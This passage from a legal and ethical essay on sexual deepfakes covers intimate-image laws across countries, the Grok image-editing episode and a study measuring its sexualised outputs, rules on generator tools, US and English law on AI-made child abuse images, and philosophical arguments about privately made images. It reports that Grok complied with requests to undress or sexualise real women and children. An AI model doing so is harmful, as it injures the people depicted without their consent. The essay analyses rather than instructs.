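| Australia (federal) | Criminal Code, as amended in September 2024 | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if sent by phone or internet |
| Victoria, Australia | Crimes Act 1958, as amended from July 2023 | Covered if contrary to community standards | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if contrary to community standards |
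| South Korea | Special law on sexual crimes, as amended in October 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Covered if done knowingly | Covered |
| United States (federal) | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if published online, with intent to harm or actual harm |
| Texas | Penal Code, section 21.165, as amended in 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if sent electronically |
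| European Union | Directive of May 2024, for national laws by 14 June 2027 | Only if later made public | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if made public and likely to cause serious harm |

Whether a law applies depends heavily on the answer to the first question. Every law in the table covers at least some sharing, about half cover creation without sharing, and only South Korea's covers possession and viewing.

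### Grok and images that sexualise without nudity

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualised images in the following weeks, including images of children. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation that found users had also got ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

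Many of the women in the Grok images were not nude, which makes the second question of the check difficult. In English law the answer depends on how section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines "intimate state". The definition includes sexual acts, anything else that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. "Exposed" includes parts covered only by underwear and parts visible through wet or transparent clothing. But the definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding.

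So an image that puts a colleague in her underwear normally counts, even though she is not nude. An image that puts her in an ordinary bikini probably doesn't, because a bikini is not underwear and people commonly see that much bare skin on beaches. If the creator makes the bikini transparent or gives her a sexual pose, the image probably counts.

The setting may also matter. Suppose someone edits a bikini onto a photograph of a politician at her desk. A prosecutor could argue that people don't ordinarily see bikinis in an office. The defence could reply that "of a kind" refers to the clothing and the amount of skin, not the setting. The wording allows both readings, so a conviction would be uncertain.

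Under the US Take It Down Act, an image of someone in underwear does not meet the definition unless it also shows sexually explicit conduct. Posting the same picture could therefore be a crime in Manchester but legal under federal law in Chicago.

### Measuring what users asked for

The best measurement of these requests comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). To get close to a random sample of Grok's public conversations, the researchers, at Delft University of Technology, had ten accounts check Grok's replies page at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. This gave them about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041.

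They then ran an AI model over those conversations to find cases where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643 cases. One annotator checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with usable images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the figure to 2.94%.

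Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of the confirmed conversations, for sexualised outfits in 54.1%, and for clothes to be removed or more skin to be shown in 42.2%. These categories overlap because most conversations contained more than one kind of request. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

The figure of 3% is a reasonable estimate for public image requests in those five weeks, but it doesn't cover the peak of the episode, which came earlier, or private conversations with Grok. The researchers could not check whether anyone had consented, though people who publicly ask a chatbot to undress a stranger rarely have the stranger's consent. The finding that 22.7% of the targets were private individuals is much weaker, because the model's classifications of people's public roles were right only 52% of the time when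 the researchers checked them.

The percentages don't show how many of the 1,526 cases were crimes, because the researchers sorted requests by type and not by any statute's definition. Replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, which appeared in 5.2% of cases, is the category most likely to fall below the English threshold. But a user could ask for swimwear and a sexual pose in the same conversation, which might bring the image above it. The category for removing clothes includes requests to open a shirt, and the resulting image may show no more than people see in the street. Changes to facial expressions, in 5.1% of cases, could fall on either side of the threshold.

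Grok also makes the first question harder to answer, because a single request in a public thread can lead to an image being both created and shared, whereas someone using a separate app creates the image and posts it later. In England, the Grok user may have both created and shared the image, and since other people could read the request, a prosecutor might also consider the requesting offence.

### Rules for tools and platforms

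The British government first responded by bringing into force the creation offence, which Parliament had already passed. Critics had accused it of delay, and the Grok controversy prompted it to act, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Ministers also credited their public criticism with the removal of the image function. If the function was removed, the removal was incomplete or short-lived, because Fontana and colleagues found Grok producing sexualised images throughout a period that began 13 days after the English offence took effect. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms.

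Britain then extended the law to the tools. Since 29 June 2026, section 66I, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added to the Sexual Offences Act, has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer something for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A director who agrees to a company's offence, or knowingly lets it happen, can also be guilty. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing the thing for that use, so a website that advertises undressing people in photos clearly meets it.

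A general chatbot is harder to classify, since people use it mostly for other purposes. If a court decided that it was such a generator, its maker would have a defence if it could prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. Much will depend on how strictly courts interpret "reasonable". A filter that blocks the word "nude" but allows every obvious substitute should not be enough.

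The Act also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report (the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*). The penalties ministers proposed in February included fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and blocking the service in the UK (UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026)). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that individuals can also face criminal liability for failing to comply. Parts of the Act take effect on different dates, so victims should check that this duty is in force before relying on it.

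Minnesota also regulates the tools, and its law faces a free speech challenge. The law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not shown in the original photograph. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's page on the lawsuit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI, which brought the suit, argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much speech. The US Justice Department backed the challenge, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

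A federal judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

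In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) called the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad", but also wrote that people who use these apps to sexualise others are doing something bad and deserve to be shunned.

The breadth objection has some force, because Minnesota's ban, as MPR News describes it, has no exception for people who consent. An adult who wanted to make such an image of herself could not lawfully get it from a general-purpose tool. The British offence also defines a generator without mentioning consent, but its defence allows a supplier to serve consenting users if it takes all reasonable steps to stop the rest.

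### Why the gaps arise

The most common gap is private creation, largely because of how these laws developed. Many legislatures, like Hong Kong's, wrote their first intimate-image laws to stop former partners from sharing real photographs. Lawmakers could later cover synthetic images by adding a few words to the definition of an image, such as "appears to show" in the English sharing offence, but this didn't make creating the images an offence. The Take It Down Act also covers synthetic images but not their private creation.

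Explicitness thresholds create a different gap between moral wrong and legal violation. People should be able to tell in advance whether an image is criminal, and a list of body parts is much easier to apply than a ban on anything degrading. But under such a list, someone can deliberately humiliate a woman with an image that stays just below the threshold. A vaguer test, like South Korea's, covers more of these images but gives people less warning of what is illegal.

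Requiring proof of intent or harm narrows the law further. If an American posts a synthetic image of a colleague as a joke and says he never meant to hurt her, the prosecutor has to show that publishing it did harm her. Before 2024, a Korean who kept his images to himself could say that he never planned to distribute them. Lawmakers add these requirements to avoid punishing carelessness or bad taste, but the requirements shift attention from the consent of the person shown to the intent of the person who made or shared the image. England's creation offence avoids this by making consent the test.

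Concerns about free speech and privacy also hold legislatures back. In the United States, the First Amendment requires courts to closely scrutinize laws that single out images by their content, so lawmakers have a reason to make harm part of the offense and to make exceptions for matters of public concern. Elsewhere, the concern is more often privacy at home. Many people who think a man should not make such an image still hesitate to let the police search his computer for it.

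The police also rarely learn about an image that nobody shares, and the person shown often never does either. England's three-year limit makes this worse because it runs from the day of the offence. The DEFIANCE Act would do better by giving the person shown ten years to sue, starting when she discovers the image or turns 18, whichever is later.

### How the check goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to read a bill as a law. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January, but that did not let an American woman sue under it, because a bill must also pass the House and normally needs the president's signature. The mistake is reasonable, since headlines like "Senate passes deepfake bill" often make the process sound finished.

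A law can also be passed before it applies. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's article from May, said that the Crime and Policing Act would take effect on 29 June. The ban on tools did start that day. But in July, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked Schedule 13 as "prospective", meaning that it had not come into force. That schedule contains new offences, such as secretly copying an intimate picture that someone had shared for limited viewing. Someone who relied on the article's date would have wrongly thought that those offences already applied. The British government's legislation website lists the start date under each section, so this is quick to check.

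Lawyers also mistake sharing offences for creation offences. *Sharing images without consent*, a web page by the law firm Richard Nelson LLP, attributes the crime of creating explicit deepfakes to the Online Safety Act 2023. That Act introduced the offences of sharing and threatening to share. The creation offence came from the 2025 Act and took effect in February 2026, as the page later explains. The error implies that someone who made an image in 2024 and showed it to nobody committed a crime, but the creation offence was not yet in force.

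Minnesota's ban on nudification tools was aimed at providers of the technology. Even while it was in force, a news report that the state had "banned nudification" did not mean that a student who used an app had broken that law. A court has blocked the ban, but its order left Minnesota's other laws untouched, including the one against sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, so what the student does with an image may still be illegal.

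## Judging images that show a child, real or invented

In England, someone who makes a synthetic sexual image of an adult colleague faces at most six months in prison. If the image shows a 15-year-old classmate, the maximum is ten years, and keeping a copy is also a crime. So before applying the rules for adults, someone judging a case should find out how old the person shown is or appears to be. They should then find out whether that person exists, because American law treats an invented child very differently from a real one.

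Many statutes still use the term "child pornography", but courts and police increasingly prefer "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) because it more accurately describes what such images record.

### When the image shows an identifiable child

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or share an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of anyone under 18. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, including one made with an AI tool. English courts treat downloading as making, because it creates a new copy. Possession is a separate offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

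These offences are wider than the adult ones. A jury decides whether an image is indecent, so the image does not have to show particular body parts. The child's agreement is normally no defence, and neither is the excuse that it was a joke. The three-year deadline for prosecuting the adult creation offence does not apply.

Suppose a 15-year-old uses an app to make a sexual image of a classmate and sends it to a friend, who keeps it. The first pupil has probably committed crimes by making and distributing an indecent image of a child. The friend has probably committed one by possessing it, though he would not have under the rules for images of adults. Both are old enough to be prosecuted, since criminal responsibility in England begins at ten. The friend would have had a defence if he had received the image without asking for it and got rid of it promptly.

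American federal law reaches a similar result in a different way. Its definition of child pornography includes an image created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Possessing such an image is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the child is under 12. The production offence for altered images requires an intent to distribute them, but someone who makes an image for himself and knowingly keeps it is guilty of possession. Private creation is therefore usually a serious crime if the person shown is 17, although federal law does not prohibit it if she is an adult.

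"Sexually explicit conduct" does not include all nudity, so a few images fall outside the definition. The Take It Down Act partly fills this gap. It sets a prison term of up to three years for anyone who publishes a nude forgery of a minor to humiliate or harass the child or for sexual gratification.

Courts sentence children far more leniently than adults, and in the United States a state juvenile court would normally hear the case. Even so, the pupil has committed an offence that legislatures wrote with adult abusers in mind. *Explaining peer-generated AI-CSAM* (2026), a criminology paper, calls the images young people make of their peers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the same term used for images made by adults. The label reflects how seriously the law takes the act, but a 15-year-old who acted with little thought may be much less to blame than an adult who did the same thing.

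### How American law came to protect some images of invented children

The American rule starts with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscenity at home. Officers searching a man's house for betting records had found three reels of film, decided they were obscene and arrested him. The First Amendment does not normally protect obscenity, which in current law means sexual material that appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value.

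Georgia argued that if it could protect its citizens' bodies, it could protect their minds. The Court replied that this seemed to amount to claiming a right to "control the moral content of a person's thoughts". Georgia also argued that obscene films might lead to sexual crimes. The Court saw little evidence for this, and compared banning possession on that ground to banning chemistry books because a reader might distil spirits at home. But in a footnote it allowed that "compelling reasons" might justify a ban on possessing other kinds of material.

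In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which involved a man who sold two films of boys to an undercover police officer, the Supreme Court held that states may ban sexual material made with real children even if it is not obscene. It reasoned that the films were a permanent record of abuse, that each new viewer added to the child's injury, and that the trade gave people a financial motive to abuse more children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish possession of this material at home, because Ohio was trying to protect the victims rather than the viewer's mind.

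All of these reasons depend on a real child being involved. In 1996 Congress nevertheless banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if no child was involved and the image was not obscene. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It did not rule on the separate provision on altered pictures of real children, because nobody had challenged it, but observed that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children". Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions under that provision.

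Congress tried again in 2003. It created a new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene depictions of minors, including drawings and computer-generated images. Under its express terms, the minor need not exist. Congress also changed the rules of proof for realistic images. A prosecutor may now show that an image is indistinguishable from one of a real child, and the defendant can avoid conviction on that charge by proving that nobody used a real child to make it.

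In 2003, lawmakers thought the second situation would be rare. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) quotes the Senate's prediction, in its report on the bill, that making realistic images without a child would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future. The forecast was fair then, but twenty years later a man with a laptop could make hundreds of these images.

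### What the court decided in Anderegg

*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which the Seventh Circuit decided on 25 August, is the first federal appeals ruling to apply these precedents to home possession of images from a modern AI generator. According to the government, Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring obscene material to someone under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

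All three judges agreed with the trial judge that section 1466A is unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's possession of obscene images at home. The government conceded that the images could not be linked to any real child and that the possession charge rested entirely on what he kept in his house.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the court pointed out that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only pornography showing adults. The court answered that the decision had depended on where the films were, not what they showed.

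The government could override the right only if it had a compelling reason. It offered four: that abusers could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse material, and that investigators could no longer tell real images from artificial ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in *Ashcroft*. The Seventh Circuit admitted to "some misgivings" about following that decision, but a lower court cannot overrule it.

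The production, distribution and transfer charges remain, so a man in Wisconsin may have a constitutional right to keep an obscene image of an invented child on his laptop and still go to prison for making it there. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, so the court did not have to decide whether that result makes sense. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it does not protect anyone whose images show an identifiable child.

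Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence that Judge Kolar joined. In it, Lee asked the Supreme Court for more guidance on artificial images "if an appropriate case should arise". Lee also noted that Justices Thomas and O'Connor had both warned in 2002 that technology might make the laws against real abuse material unenforceable. The government had until 23 November to seek Supreme Court review, unless it got more time or asked for a rehearing, and there is no public sign that it did either.

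Commentators have since pressed for a change in the law. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argued that the 2002 Court could not have imagined such material at this scale and that its reasoning should be reconsidered. In *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026) proposed a narrower ban based on Thomas's opinion. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the rules.

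### Receiving an image, and the rule in England

Ten months before *Anderegg*, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction under the same statute in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). Officers had found three obscene anime images on Seaton's computer, along with a cache of real abuse material. Seaton argued that he could not be guilty over the anime images because they showed no real child. The court replied that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children".

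The two rulings can be reconciled because the charges were different. A jury convicted Seaton of *receiving* the anime images, and the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to import it or have someone supply it. So someone who downloads such an image may commit a crime by receiving it, and someone who generates it may commit a crime by producing it. *Anderegg* protects only keeping the image, which its owner had almost no lawful way to get.

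In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argued that nobody could mistake a crude cartoon for a real child, and that the law should not treat it like a realistic AI image. In the Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), the government gave up its right to respond, as it often does when it expects the Court to reject a petition.

Whether the child exists matters much less in English law. If a sexual image looks like a photograph and gives the impression of showing a child, it is a crime to make, share or possess it, even at home. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings and cartoons. It punishes possession of pornographic and grossly offensive images of children, including imaginary children, with up to three years in prison. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence aimed at tools built or adapted to generate abuse images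 of children.

| What the image shows | US federal law | English law |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable child, in a realistic image | Possessing and sharing are crimes, and possession normally catches private creation | Making, possessing and sharing are crimes |
| Invented child, in a realistic image | Making, receiving and sharing are crimes if the image is obscene, but the Seventh Circuit protects possession at home | Making, possessing and sharing are crimes |
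| Invented child, in a drawing or cartoon | The same obscenity rules apply | Possessing is a crime if the image is pornographic and grossly offensive, and sharing may break obscenity law |

### What could be wrong with an image of a child who does not exist?

A real woman shown in a sexual image without her consent has an obvious complaint. An invented child has no consent to violate or reputation to damage, yet most people are sure there is something wrong with making a sexual image of one. If they are right, the explanation must lie in how the image affects other people, how the tool became able to make it, or what it means to enjoy it.

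**Risk to other children.** An abuser might show such an image to a child to make abuse look normal, or a viewer might go on to abuse a child. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025; published in *AI & Society* in 2026) sets out the risks most fully. It lists the creation of images of children who had never been abused, further harm to known survivors, grooming, sexual extortion and the normalising of abuse. It also suggests that AI material could draw people into offending by making it easier to start, desensitising them and weakening their inhibitions.

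The paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment. Several of the harms it lists also depend on the image showing a real child. Nobody can blackmail an invented child or injure a survivor whose likeness the image does not use. Grooming, normalisation and the path into offending are the listed harms that apply to wholly invented children.

The evidence for that path is weak. In a footnote, the Seventh Circuit called its own reading "inconclusive". It cited a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which found that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside their offence. But these offenders were convicted under the ordinary child pornography laws, and the figure cannot show whether images led to the conduct or the same interest led to both. The commission's 2012 report said that most research did not find that viewing such material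 causes sexual offences in people without other risk factors.

Sceptics go further and argue that artificial images might protect children by giving people who are attracted to children a substitute. The Supreme Court made the related point in *Ashcroft* that few producers would risk prison by abusing a child if artificial images would serve as well as real ones. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn against treating the material as a tool for reducing harm. Their warning seems right, since the substitution theory is no better supported than the escalation theory. It also assumes that people who have artificial images lose interest in real ones.

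An argument from risk can succeed morally even if it fails in court. The First Amendment requires the government to show a strong and direct connection with abuse before it bans speech. A person deciding whether to use these images needs much less evidence. If there is a real possibility that using them will make him more dangerous to children, and all he loses by abstaining is gratification, he ought to abstain.

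The philosopher Neil Levy (2002), in *Virtual Child Pornography*, reviewed the evidence on harm to children soon after *Ashcroft* and also found it inconclusive. Levy argued instead that the images are wrong because they make inequality sexually exciting, since sex between an adult and a child is unequal by its nature. Levy thought this contributes to the subordination of women in a society that already treats them as less than men's equals.

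The argument has the advantage that it applies even when no real child is involved, and to drawings as well as realistic images. But on this argument the victims are adult women, which is surely not what most people have in mind when they object. It also seems to condemn a great deal of legal pornography and fiction in which one person dominates another. It is hard to see how one image on one laptop subordinates anyone, although a large and open market in such images might.

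A defender could drop the claim about women's status and say that it is bad to take pleasure in a child's powerlessness, whatever the consequences. That is probably closer to what people feel. But it is a judgement about character, so the defender still has to explain why making the image is worse than having the fantasy.

**Real victims in the training data.** AI tools learn to make images from existing ones, some of which show real abuse. The *Anderegg* concurrence cites a finding that a major training dataset contained hundreds of such pictures. PACT, a child-protection group, objects in its response to the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, that AI images are "not created in a vacuum". 404 Media's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Is Not a 'Victimless Crime'* had made a similar argument after Anderegg's arrest. On this view, a survivor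 has a complaint even if nobody could recognise her in the new image, because someone is using the record of her abuse to make more sexual images of children. Judge Lee added that if developers want real abuse material to train on, artificial images could increase the demand for it.

A sceptic will say that a few hundred abuse pictures among billions make little difference, and that a tool may be able to combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from pornography. The sceptic may add that someone who uses the same tool to draw a lighthouse also benefits from the tainted data. This comparison is weak, because the content of the abuse pictures contributes nothing to the lighthouse but may contribute a good deal to a sexual image of a child. But the argument depends on the tool. It is strongest where someone has deliberately trained a model on abuse material,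 and it would no longer apply if a developer could show that the training data were clean. Judge Lee said that the record in *Anderegg* was too thin to settle the matter.

Whether a tool was trained on images of real victims might matter in court one day. The 2003 defence requires proof that nobody used a real child to produce the image, and a prosecutor could argue that an image from such a tool fails that test.

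**The burden on investigators.** Police who find a realistic image have to work out whether a child needs rescuing. The concurrence quotes the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American tip line, as saying that even images of invented children strain resources and get in the way of identifying real victims. Offenders may also disguise a photograph of real abuse as an artificial image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 8,029 AI images and videos as showing realistic abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a legal charity's summary of the foundation's findings, reports that 3,443 of these were videos, an increase of 26,385% in a year, which implies a total of 13 the year before.

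In *Ashcroft*, the Court rejected this argument, reasoning that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The 2003 rules of proof also ease the burden on prosecutors somewhat, since a defendant who says that an image is artificial has to prove it. But the rules don't help investigators, who can still spend a week looking for a child who doesn't exist.

This argument is stronger morally than its record in court suggests. Anyone who shares a realistic image can foresee that it may waste the time of people trying to find abused children, much as a hoax emergency call does. But the argument applies mainly to sharing. An image kept on a laptop wastes investigators' time only if the police search the laptop, and a cartoon wastes hardly any.

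Together, the arguments make a strong case against sharing a realistic image of an invented child. The case against making one and keeping it private is weaker, because it rests on an uncertain risk, on training data that the maker usually knows nothing about, and on the view that nobody should enjoy such an image.

### The Anderegg ruling and morality

*Anderegg* does not support the claim that keeping such images is morally acceptable. A right to be left alone can cover wrongful acts, and *Stanley* granted this one on the assumption that the films were obscene. The Court quoted a scholar's remark that obscenity "is not crime" but "sin". It did not dispute that obscenity is a sin, but it denied that Georgia could use the criminal law to save a person from it.

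The judges in *Anderegg* found that the government had repeated arguments the Supreme Court had already rejected, without offering the stronger evidence the Court had asked for. They did not find the images harmless. Better evidence of a link to abuse could change both the legal answer and the moral one. The ruling does have a limited bearing on morality, because *Stanley* gives a serious reason for keeping the police out of people's private reading and viewing.

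## Judging an image that was made and never shown to anyone

Suppose a man makes a synthetic sexual image of a colleague, looks at it alone and tells nobody. This has been a crime in England since February 2026, but it probably still isn't one in Hong Kong. People usually condemn such images because they cause distress, gossip and lost work, but these harms all depend on the colleague finding out or somebody else seeing the image. If neither happens, they can't explain how he has wronged her, if he has.

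Defendants already rely on this point. In September 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced a doctoral student to 18 months in prison for creating more than 1,100 such images, as Park reported in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues* (2026). The images showed seven women from his research group. At the appeal hearing in November, his lawyer asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that there was no evidence the student had shared the images or meant to, and that the computer had saved the files automatically, according to 郝 (2026), in *用AI伪造色情影像1141份，在韩留学中国博士生获刑1年半*. The women refused the 49 million won that the student had deposited as compensation, and the court plans to rule on 15 December. South Korea punishes creation without sharing, so the lack of sharing could only reduce the sentence, though it might matter much more morally.

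### Öhman's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman gave the problem its best-known form in 2020. He imagined someone, A, who puts videos of herself online. B feeds them to an AI tool and generates a pornographic video of her, knowing that she would disapprove. Öhman then added two conditions: A can never find out, and nobody can pass the video to anyone else. He thought that three claims about this case were each plausible but could not all be true:

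1. Making the image without the person's consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is usually not wrong.
3. Under the two conditions, nothing morally relevant separates making the image from having the fantasy.

Öhman called this the "pervert's dilemma". The legal philosopher John Danaher dislikes the name because it suggests that the problem arises only for people with bad sexual attitudes. He proposed "the fantasiser's dilemma" instead in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

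Few people will want to avoid the dilemma by condemning fantasy. Karaian's *Addressing Deepfake Porn Doesn't Require New Criminal Laws* cites a survey of 1,516 adults in which 51.7% of the women and 61.9% of the men had fantasised about sex with a celebrity. That doesn't prove that fantasy is innocent, but anyone who condemns it is condemning most adults and needs a strong reason to do so. Öhman's claim covers only ordinary fantasies, so a reader can accept it and still worry about someone who dwells on violent ones.

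A relevant difference between the fantasy and the image is harder to find than it seems. Effort doesn't reliably separate them, since an elaborate fantasy takes effort and an app can make an image with one click. The image exists outside the maker's head, but this seems to matter mainly because other people might find it, and Öhman's conditions rule that out.

The remaining option is to accept that B did nothing wrong. Öhman thought most people would refuse, though he admitted he had no data.

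### Files that can leak

No ordinary file meets Öhman's conditions. Danaher thinks making such an image is wrong partly because it creates something that people can easily share and use to humiliate the person shown. In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, an expert opinion on law reform, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) reject "sexual fantasy" as a defence for the same reason. A fantasy stays in someone's head, but a file can get out if its owner shares it, makes a mistake or gets hacked.

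The defence in Seoul rather supports them, because if the student's computer did save copies he never meant to keep, he did not control how many existed. Someone who makes the image on a website has even less control, because a company's server also handles the pictures.

The person shown has a complaint even if the image never leaks. The maker exposed her to a serious risk for his own gratification, and she couldn't protect herself because she didn't know about it. Someone who secretly stores petrol in the flat below hers wrongs her in a similar way, even if the petrol never catches fire.

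The objection that a private image might leak weakens as the risk of a leak falls. Suppose a man makes a sexual image of a colleague offline, encrypts the file and deletes it an hour later. He has exposed the colleague to very little danger, so if risk is the whole problem, he has done almost nothing wrong. That seems odd, because most people who object to a careless man making such an image would say that the careful man did the same thing and hid it better.

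Danaher says he might find the images less problematic if there were no risk at all, but he doubts that arguing about a technology nobody has is of much practical use. He is right that we can condemn an actual maker without this thought experiment. The thought experiment is still useful because "nobody else would ever have seen it" is a natural defence. Someone who answers only that files can leak concedes that a careful enough maker does nothing wrong.

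### A practice that degrades women

Öhman himself answers that the case of A and B leaves out what makes the image wrong. He borrows the term "level of abstraction", which is roughly how much of an act's context a description ignores. He thinks that if we know only that A posted some videos and B altered them in secret, B's act is no worse than a fantasy. But men make most of these images, and make them of women. Öhman argues that the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single image does. Sexual fantasy is different, because people of both sexes fantasise and would do so in an equal society.

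To show that a group can have a complaint when no individual does, he cites an all-white fraternity at a university in the American South that hired Black students to play slaves at its annual party. The students were willing and well paid, but most people on campus still thought the party was an insult to Black people. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) defends a recent version of the view that gendered power is central to the wrong.

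Öhman's argument is weakest in the case he designed it for, an image that only B ever sees. Levy's argument about images of invented children had the same weakness when applied to a single image on one laptop. Guests and neighbours see an insulting party, but nobody except B sees this image. Danaher similarly says that whether these images belong to a system of oppression depends on how people share them and use them as weapons.

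A defender could reply that B supports the practice just by using the tool, since his visit or payment helps keep the supplier in business. That is a good reason not to use such tools. But supporting the supplier is wrong in the way that buying from a cruel employer is, and it gives the woman in the picture no stronger complaint than any other woman has.

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, sympathises with arguments about the degradation of women but points out that they do not explain why the person shown, in particular, may object. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, imagines the victim as a rich, white, heterosexual Western man instead. Kirkpatrick suspects that most people would think this man is wronged too, although nobody could plausibly say that the image helps to oppress men like him. Öhman said that an image of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems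 worse than one of George W. Bush. That may be true, but it does not explain what is wrong with the image of Bush.

Karaian doubts that hatred of women drives most makers. She quotes a clinical psychologist, David Ley, who thinks loss, shame, hope and fantasy motivate more of these cases than misogyny and anger do. Even if Ley is right, Öhman's argument still holds, because people can take part in a degrading practice without feeling hostility. The white students at the party, for example, may have thought they were just having fun.

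### Privacy and disrespect

The most obvious complaint the woman shown could make on her own behalf is that the maker invaded her privacy. "Audrey" in the Hong Kong case likened it to a break-in. Koplin and Bhatia (2026), a bioethicist and a health-law scholar, argue in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* that the image does not breach her privacy. In their view, sexual privacy protects facts particular to each of us, such as what our own bodies look like. Because the software doesn't have those facts, the maker learns nothing about her that he couldn't have guessed.

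They add that "nudify" apps sell the fantasy of seeing a real person's body without her consent. People who treat the resulting image as if it showed her real body make things worse for her, so that mistake is worth correcting.

Whether these images violate privacy is unsettled. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) proposes a response to them based on privacy in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual’s Moral Right to Privacy?* (Lundgren, 2025) says it is highly contentious whether false information can violate a moral right to privacy. The answer depends largely on what privacy means. If it means keeping facts about oneself from others, Koplin and Bhatia are right. If it also means deciding who may treat one's body in a sexual way, a fake can breach it, but then the objection rests mainly on the lack of consent.

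Koplin and Bhatia still think the maker acts wrongly, and call making such an image a "small-minded and morally unjustifiable act of disrespect". They argue that people have an interest in how others depict and see them, and that a vivid image can distort someone's view of a woman more than a daydream would. They also point out that many people find it devastating to learn that others have looked at such images of them.

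If nobody finds out about the image, the woman is never distressed by it, so her distress can't be what makes the act wrong. But the maker knows how most people would feel about it, and by going ahead he treats her wishes as if they didn't count. Her interest in how others see her is also still partly at stake, because he looks at the image himself. How he comes to see her may matter a good deal if they work together, but it matters much less if she is a film star he will never meet.

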